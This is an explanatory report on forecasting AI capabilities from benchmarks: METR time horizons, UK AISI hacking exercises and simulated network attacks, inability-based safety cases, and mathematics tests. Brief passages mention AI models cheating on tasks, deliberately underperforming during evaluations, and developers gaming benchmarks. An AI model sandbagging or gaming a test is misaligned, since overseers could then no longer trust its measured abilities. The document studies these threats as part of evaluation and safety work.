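If each vote is 99.9% accurate and a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a billion, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing all the moves. Without voting, the chance of success would be practically zero.

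This calculation again assumes independent errors, but some moves were unusually difficult for the model, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, so the researchers discarded very long or badly formatted answers. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured accuracy on a random sample of moves and used it to decide how many votes they needed. The error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks, so the forecast from single steps to a million steps worked. But they supplied the strategy and the division into steps themselves. They leave open how a system could find a good division by itself, which it would have to do on most long projects.

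## Software tasks from minutes to weeks

Meyerson and colleagues could forecast a million moves from a sample of single moves because they had already divided the puzzle into steps. Software projects rarely come divided into steps. METR's time horizon avoids the need for them by measuring a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR published its first estimates in March 2025, so forecasts based on them can now be checked against later results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's graph of rising horizons with helping to start a campaign to slow AI development.

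### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task counts as one hour. Where METR has no usable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

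Each agent then attempts every task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Staff review suspicious runs for cheating and rescore them if necessary. Because some tasks are very similar, METR groups them into families and gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where *n* is the size of its family. A family of nine similar tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated ones.

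The last step is to fit the logistic curve, P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s), separately for each model. The fit chooses the 50% point *h* and the slope *s* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Solving for the task length at which the model succeeds with probability *p* gives

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/s).

For *p* = 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is simply *h*. For *p* = 80%, the bracket equals a quarter, so

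80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/s).

If *h* is 12 hours and the slope is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours. With a slope of 1, it would be 3 hours.

A model with a two-hour 50% horizon can solve some two-hour tasks every time and others never. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all of METR's data. Repeated runs of one model on one task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with the 60% they would expect if the runs were independent. Running an agent eight times on one task therefore provides much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks.

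### The seven-month trend

Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons for frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Horizons grew roughly exponentially, doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

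To include the oldest models, the researchers had to add 66 tiny tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds. This was a risk because success rates dropped abruptly between these tasks and the ones that take more than a minute. So they fitted a trend to models from 2023 onwards without the tiny tasks and extended it backwards. It agreed with the trend since 2019, though the recent trend was about 20% faster.

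The researchers also read a sample of failed runs to see what had changed. In 12 of 31 failures, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, and its most common mistake was giving up too early. Better recovery from errors matters most on long tasks.

Kwa and colleagues used the trend to forecast when a model would have a 50% horizon of one month (167 working hours). Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They warned that the interval reflected only noise in their data, and that the trend itself might change. They expected that training models to act as agents, and eventually using AI to automate AI research, would more likely speed up the trend than slow it down.

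The trend already showed signs of speeding up. o3 was clearly above the line, and if the pace of 2024 and early 2025 continued, a one-month horizon would probably arrive in 2027, or possibly in late 2026. But only seven frontier models came from that period, so the researchers had little confidence in this version of the forecast.

### How the forecasts did

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The table shows the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

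| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure hardly changed, partly because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models. But the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth in horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. Most of that change came from the tasks, and METR thinks that the new ones have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

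That same month, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the highest 50% horizon any model would have at the end of 2026. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have accelerated, Cotra chose a higher median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. METR staff answered a similar question in an informal poll, which was conditional on METR still reporting a comparable measure by then.

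Within weeks, Cotra considered her median forecast too low. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks rated at more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Agents had also produced web browsers and compilers that would take people weeks or months to write, though with flaws. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress.

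METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new task set includes much longer tasks, and that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, though the models still fell short on work that requires judgement.

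The 2025 forecast was right that horizons would keep growing exponentially, but its growth rate was much too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Doubling that every seven months gives eight hours by November 2026, and starting instead from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 gives about 12 hours. If a work week is 40 hours, these projections were too low by a factor of three to five after less than two years.

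The date of the one-month horizon is still unknown, but at the new rate it would be around mid-2027, about two years before the central estimate and a year before the start of the 80% interval. A developer that had planned to have its safeguards ready by 2029 would not have them in time. The faster version of the forecast, in which the researchers had little confidence, now looks more accurate. Cotra's median was also too low, but a horizon of one work week was within the forecast range, at about the 80th percentile.

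The forecast was too slow partly because the long-run trend included the years before 2023, when horizons grew more slowly. Forecasters who relied more on recent models did better, but they had few data points and could not know whether the faster pace would last. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on compute and could no longer expand so quickly. Doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so growth had not slowed by November.

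The faster pace may not apply to other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. A forecaster who applied the software doubling time to work that is harder to check could well make the opposite mistake and expect progress too soon.

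### How failures on easy tasks distort the curve

A model's results on very short tasks can change its estimated horizon on long ones. When METR refitted Claude Opus 4.6's curve with every task under 15 minutes counted as a success, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, from about 70 minutes to over two hours.

The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which predicts near-certain success on tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon unless its slope is shallow. Models occasionally fail such tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalises a curve that gives a very low probability to a result that occurred. If a model succeeds at nine of ten very short tasks, a curve that predicts 90% success makes this result about 39 times as probable as one that predicts 99.9%.

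The fit has only two constants, so it accommodates the failures mainly by flattening the curve. This lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks but raises it on long ones, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR's figures imply that Opus 4.6's slope was about 0.6 with the actual results and about 1 after the change. The two curves give these predictions.

| Task length | Actual results | Tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes |
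|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.8% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 90% |
| 6 hours | 60% | 60% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 36% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 18% |

The curves cross at about six hours. They differ slightly at one minute but widely at 40 hours, where the predicted chance of success is almost twice as high on the flatter curve as on the steeper one. Neither curve is based on results from tasks that long.

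Among the models METR tested, this change substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6. Weaker models have their 50% points in the middle of the task range, where many results on both sides constrain the curve. The 50% point for Opus 4.6 was near the upper end, and METR had no tasks over 30 hours with which to test whether the curve should fall more steeply.

A modelling mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect. The fitting method included a penalty for steep slopes, which flattened every curve and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

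To make the fit less sensitive to stray failures, one can cap predicted success at 99.5%, so that the curve always allows for an occasional slip, or give all models the same slope. METR tried these and other reasonable methods on Opus 4.6, and the resulting 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two.

Short tasks cause a second problem. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the relationship, which improved predictions for groups of tasks left out of the fit. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between two and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

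Models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, from GPT-4, with a horizon of about three and a half minutes on the revised tasks, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of an hour. Some of the measured acceleration since 2023 may therefore come from a range where human time predicts difficulty poorly. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that longer tasks may not follow the same line. There may be another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, or a steep one, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect either.

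### Too few long tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. The January revision raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

By a rough calculation, 31 tasks give only an imprecise estimate of a model's horizon. Suppose a model solves half of them, and that it either always or never solves any given task. Chance alone will typically move its success rate by about nine points. With a slope of 0.6, that changes the horizon by a factor of 1.8, and a deviation twice as large changes it by a factor of 3.5. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was about as wide as this suggests, from about 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. The upper end is further from the estimate because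 METR had no tasks long enough to rule out a very long horizon.

A few tasks can strongly affect such an estimate. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including five machine-learning research tasks rated at eight hours each. When METR left out all the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to a little over seven hours. Its success rates on four of the research tasks were between 86% and 100%, compared with between 0% and 50% for its predecessor. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at optimisation tasks, and several of the longest tasks happened to be of this kind.

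The task lengths are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks in any noisy list tend to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

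In April 2026, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's graph might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the graph and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR could still tell that a model had passed some lower threshold, which may be all that an early-warning system needs. But until it had longer tasks, it could no longer reliably measure how far past the threshold a model was, or how fast the best models were improving.

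### Are the tasks realistic?

The most common objection to the time horizon is that METR's tasks are too tidy, because they are self-contained, have clear goals, and are scored automatically. Real software work often involves other people, changing requirements, and standards that no automatic test covers. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign that progress on the messier ones was levelling off.

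This supports using the trend, but only for the kinds of messiness found in METR's tasks, all of which a computer could score. METR concedes that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. It also says that the right comparison for a two-hour horizon is what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knows the project would be faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

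*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is very large. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is indirect because the extrapolations used Epoch AI's index of general capability to estimate the models' horizons on METR's tasks. But a large gap is consistent with METR's expectation that horizons will vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work.

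If internal horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, the gap would stay constant, and real research work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half, since a 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, which would make the lag longer and increasingly hard to predict. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but the slower growth is a more serious problem for forecasts than the size of the gap.

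Critics also point out that few tasks determine the results for any one range of task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* notes that there were only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them from hacking contests, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them. It argues that a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests, because METR has published descriptions of its tasks. METR keeps most of the tasks themselves private, which prevents developers from training on the answers but not from practising the same kind of problem.

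### Are the human times reliable?

Another objection concerns the people METR times, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A typical task has only about four attempts, and METR uses only the successful ones to calculate task lengths. On the longer tasks in the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, so METR left out nearly half. If the people who fail would have needed more time than those who succeed, tasks will look shorter than they are. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the revised tasks have no valid human time and rely on an expert's estimate.

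METR replies that its task lengths are, if anything, probably too long, because its testers start without the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. The two errors bias the task lengths in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how much such problems matter. Taking failed human attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

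The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. Doubts about the human testers therefore matter more for estimating what a model can do today than for estimating how fast models are improving.

This protection fails if the errors depend on the length of the task. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. METR would have underestimated the strongest models' horizons by more than the weakest models', so the true growth rate would be faster than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data and has asked METR for the records.

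## Small hacking exercises and simulated network attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking. A late warning about hacking ability does more harm than one about ordinary software skills, because defenders need time to strengthen their networks before attackers can use a model that hacks well.

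### Exercises and ranges

AISI tests models with short hacking exercises and simulated network attacks. In each exercise, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 95 exercises at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. AISI timed experts on over a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates of completion time for the rest.

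The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

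The ranges are closer to real attacks, but in early 2026 AISI had only two, which was too few to estimate a time horizon, so it used the exercises to measure the pace of progress.

### A trend that kept speeding up

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that the length of tasks models could complete half the time rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The report gives eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress might have been faster. Models still did badly on simulated networks at that time. On one network with nine stages, they completed the easiest of the first three stages increasingly often but rarely completed the other two.

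AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time had fallen from eight months to 4.7 by February 2026, which raises the implied growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold a year. The new estimate covered models released since late 2024 and used 80% horizons. It seemed robust, since leaving out any one model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar 4.2 months from METR's software results. These checks show that the trend did not depend on a single past model, but the next model may still depart from it.

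In April, the next two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to complete Cooling Tower. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. That checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

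AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its completed runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

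### How much notice the exercises gave

The exercises showed that models would manage longer attacks, but they were a poor guide to when. A forecaster in early 2026 estimating when a model would succeed at half of all 20-hour attacks could have started from the 50% horizon of about one hour that models had in mid-2025. Reaching 20 hours would take 4.3 doublings, putting the date around mid-2028 if each doubling took eight months, or in early 2027 if each took 4.7 months. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was completing The Last Ones more than half the time by June 2026 at the latest, about two years ahead of the first forecast and at least half a year ahead of the second.

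This comparison is rough, because a range is not simply a long exercise and AISI allowed far more computation on the ranges. But the error is in the dangerous direction and is large compared with the time an organisation might need to replace old systems.

Partial progress on the range itself was a more direct warning, because Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, already got halfway through on average. But the number of steps completed does not show how close a model is to finishing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from this whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

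A model can also compare differently with other models on the exercises than on the ranges. GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier on the exercises, but on The Last Ones it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. Another downloadable model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was level with Claude Opus 4.5 on the exercises but did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model. Judging these two by the exercises alone would have overestimated how well they did on the range. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

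The two kinds of test agreed better among the leading models. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71% of expert-level exercises, Mythos Preview 69% and GPT-5.4 52%. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were also the two models that could complete the simulated network attack. This agreement is useful for judging a model that already exists, but the exercises gave no advance warning that models would complete the attack, because scores on both tests jumped with the same models.

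### What a token cap hides

To estimate time horizons, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per exercise, counting everything the model read and wrote. It allowed up to 100 million on the ranges. AISI chose the low cap so that it could compare new models with old ones. Without it, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

The cap made little difference for older models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that they usually stopped making progress early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. From November 2025, new models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as usual. Models solved about 8% of the exercises only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The same test was therefore adequate for older models but misleading for newer ones.

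A low token cap affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs scales with human completion time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A 20-hour task therefore needs roughly 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every model would have scored zero on it under the exercises' cap.

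For the leading models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% horizon from about two hours to about 14. METR's formula, with slopes between 0.6 and 1, converts the longer horizon into a forecast success rate of about 75% on a 20-hour task. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded 30% of the time and the newer Mythos Preview 60%, so this simulated attack was probably harder than its length suggests. The shorter horizon gives a forecast of 29% to 50%, which happens to be closer to the actual results. But that horizon describes a model limited to 2.5 million tokens, which could not have completed the attack.

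The token cap also makes progress look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Among models released over the past year, horizons doubled every 67 to 91 days with the low cap and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Even the low-cap rate is much faster than the February estimate.

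*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on the exercises and found that all of them were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that many tokens was too few to show the models' limits. Cost was not the main obstacle. AISI's average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, so five attempts at each of 95 exercises would cost less than $5,000. A full 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, far below the thousands of dollars that van Adrichem and colleagues estimated. An attacker with a valuable target could easily afford many attempts.

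### Simple software and too few long tasks

AISI also ran the exercises with simple agent software, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages its work. In an earlier experiment, its staff spent two weeks improving this software for one leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The model also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed with ordinary software. Better software therefore partly makes up for a low token cap, and evaluators who combine simple software with a low cap may underestimate a model for both reasons. Attackers can also keep improving their software after a model's release, when the official tests are finished.

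The third weakness is the shortage of long exercises. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI had few human completion times for any of them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low cap. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt under that cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

Perfect scores on six tasks barely constrain the upper end of the curve. A model that could solve only 61% of all such tasks would still solve all six in a random sample about 5% of the time. If it could solve nearly all of them, its true horizon might be days or weeks. Repeating the same six exercises adds little information because, in METR's data, a model's attempts at the same task usually end the same way.

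These three weaknesses take different amounts of work to address. An evaluator can raise the cap or improve the software within weeks, then rerun the old exercises. Adding new long tasks takes much more work, because someone has to build them and experts have to spend days solving them.

### Targets without defenders

Attacks on the ranges were also easier than they would be in reality. On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model started with access to the network. The networks were small and contained planted weaknesses. Nobody watched for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts. A real attacker who makes a mistake may be shut out, but the model could keep trying until its tokens ran out. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but did not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones.

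Zero Energy removed some of these advantages. SpecterOps, a security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the remaining limits. The network had automatic protection on individual computers, but no people or AI systems responded to alerts. AISI had to turn off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The network had no real users or cloud services, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' own safeguards, which would normally make them refuse such work.

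This is still a large change from one generation to the next. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15 hours and cost $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. By the chain formula, increasing reliability per step from 85% to 99.5% would raise success on a 30-step attack from below 1% to 86%.

### When failure rules something out

Developers use easier tests to argue that a system is safe, as well as to estimate trends. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the inability argument, which holds that a system is acceptably safe because it lacks the capability to cause serious harm, even if it tries. Developers can't check this by letting a model attack a real power station, so the evidence has to come from safer tests that stand in for the real attack.

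*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to hacking. Evaluators first identify the easiest ways a model could help someone do serious harm, such as enabling a technically minded amateur to attack vital infrastructure as effectively as a junior security professional. They then choose exercises that test the necessary skills and set a pass mark based on how well people at each level do on them. If the model can't raise the amateur to the junior professional's level even on these exercises, the evaluators infer that it can't do so in a real attack, and that it can't enable more sophisticated attacks either.

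The inference depends on two conditions, the first of which is that the easier skill is necessary for the dangerous one. If a model can't do something that every route to a successful attack requires, it can't carry out the attack. But failing a test of one route is little evidence that the model would fail on the others. The configuration mistake in Zero Energy let models reach protected parts of the network without breaking into the outer computers. A model that failed a separate test of breaking into those computers could therefore have looked incapable of an attack it was able to complete.

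In another example, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary computer network, not on the industrial equipment. AISI therefore did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer checkpoint succeeded, which shows that AISI was right to be cautious and that a failure is evidence only about the version tested.

The second condition is that evaluators test the model at full strength. Goemans and colleagues say that, when the concern is the most capable attackers, this means giving the model good tools and agent software, training it further on relevant examples, and improving the setup until the gains become small. Evaluators must also consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming. If it failed even with a useful hint or head start, that would be stronger evidence of inability than an ordinary failure.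 Some gaps will remain, since a government's hackers may have private training examples that no evaluator has seen.

A numerical example shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model without the ability would fail their easier test 60% of the time, while a model with it would fail only 1% of the time if tested well. A failure then lowers the probability from 20% to 0.4%. But if a model with the ability would fail 30% of the time because of poor testing, a failure lowers the probability only to 11%.

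Passing is much less informative than failing. Even with good testing, a pass in this example raises the probability only from 20% to 38%, because many harmless models also pass. A model may have every skill that an attack requires and still be unable to combine them, as the differences between the exercises and the ranges suggest. If a model passes a rule-out test, the developer needs a harder test or a different argument for safety.

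Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may also bias the conclusion by leading evaluators to pick tasks on which a model does badly, and they recommend outside review. They also distinguish familiar attacks from new kinds that nobody has thought to test for. Testing can't rule out the new kinds, so the template relies on developers watching for them after release and being ready to withdraw the model.

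### What developers do when models pass

By autumn 2026, leading models had passed many of the tests that might once have shown they lacked serious hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI also built a new version of the test from flaws found between June and August 2026. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside firm Irregular, reports results from the firm's own tests, including FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor.

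| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 flaws | 5.5% | 39% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | none solved | none solved |
| Zero Energy | none solved | all completed runs |

Because the original ExploitBench was saturated, it didn't show most of GPT-6 Astra's improvement over its predecessor. Astra scored 1.3 times as high as its predecessor on that test and seven times as high on the new version. Both models scored much lower on the new version, which may mean that they had benefited from seeing the older flaws or that the newer flaws were harder to exploit.

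Irregular's results are also evidence against the assumption that a model that fails easier tasks will fail harder ones. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones. An evaluator who ruled out success on Medium and Hard challenges because the model scored 14% on Easy ones would have been wrong.

OpenAI also had experts examine the model directly. They found that, without its safeguards, the model could use previously unknown flaws to break into well-protected browsers and operating systems. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking in its safety framework. Since OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was safe because it lacked the ability, the company relied on safeguards, including training the model to refuse advanced hacking requests and monitoring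 its use.

Evaluators therefore need to test whether the safeguards hold against a determined user, which scores on hacking exercises don't measure. Low scores on the Elite challenges could still rule out the ability to carry out the most advanced attacks, but only if those attacks require the skills that the challenges measure.

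## From benchmark problems to research mathematics and office work

Published test scores have led people to both underestimate and overestimate AI progress. Most forecasters expected too little progress in mathematics because early scores on the hardest problems were low. High scores on other tests make models look closer to replacing office professionals than they turn out to be when people grade the models' work by hand.

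### The mathematics ladder

Researchers have repeatedly replaced mathematics tests with harder ones as models mastered them. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, the hardest test in the table, with OpenAI. More than 70 mathematicians wrote hundreds of new research-level problems for the test.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 57% (GPT-3.5, 2022) | 92% (GPT-4, March 2023) |
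| MATH (competition problems) | 7% (best model, 2021) | 95% (o1, September 2024) |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 12% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 74% (o1, September 2024) |
| FrontierMath (research-level problems) | under 2% (all models, November 2024) | 94% (best model, September 2026) |

Forecasts based on the early scores went wrong well before FrontierMath. MATH's creators, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), extended the trend in their small models' scores and calculated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that professional forecasters were more optimistic and expected 12.7% by June 2022. That month, Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters. Google had trained it further on mathematical text, let it write out its reasoning, and taken a majority vote over many answers. The 2021 extrapolation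 left out these changes because it considered only model size.

Forecasts for FrontierMath were also too low. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Todd was more optimistic than most, yet had predicted a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

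### What the easier tests showed

In November 2024, forecasters could extrapolate almost nothing from FrontierMath scores because every model scored near zero. AIME scores were more informative. GPT-4o solved 12% of the AIME problems, and a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved about 45%.

In the Rasch model, that jump from 12% to 45% corresponds to a gain of about 1.8 units of ability. If the next model gained as much again, and FrontierMath scores depended on ability in the same way as AIME scores, a FrontierMath score of 2% would rise to roughly 11%, and a score of 1% to roughly 6%. OpenAI announced a score of 25% for its next reasoning model, o3, in December 2024. When Epoch AI tested the version released in April 2025, it scored about 10%. So the easier test did indicate that FrontierMath scores would soon rise from near zero, but not exactly how fast.

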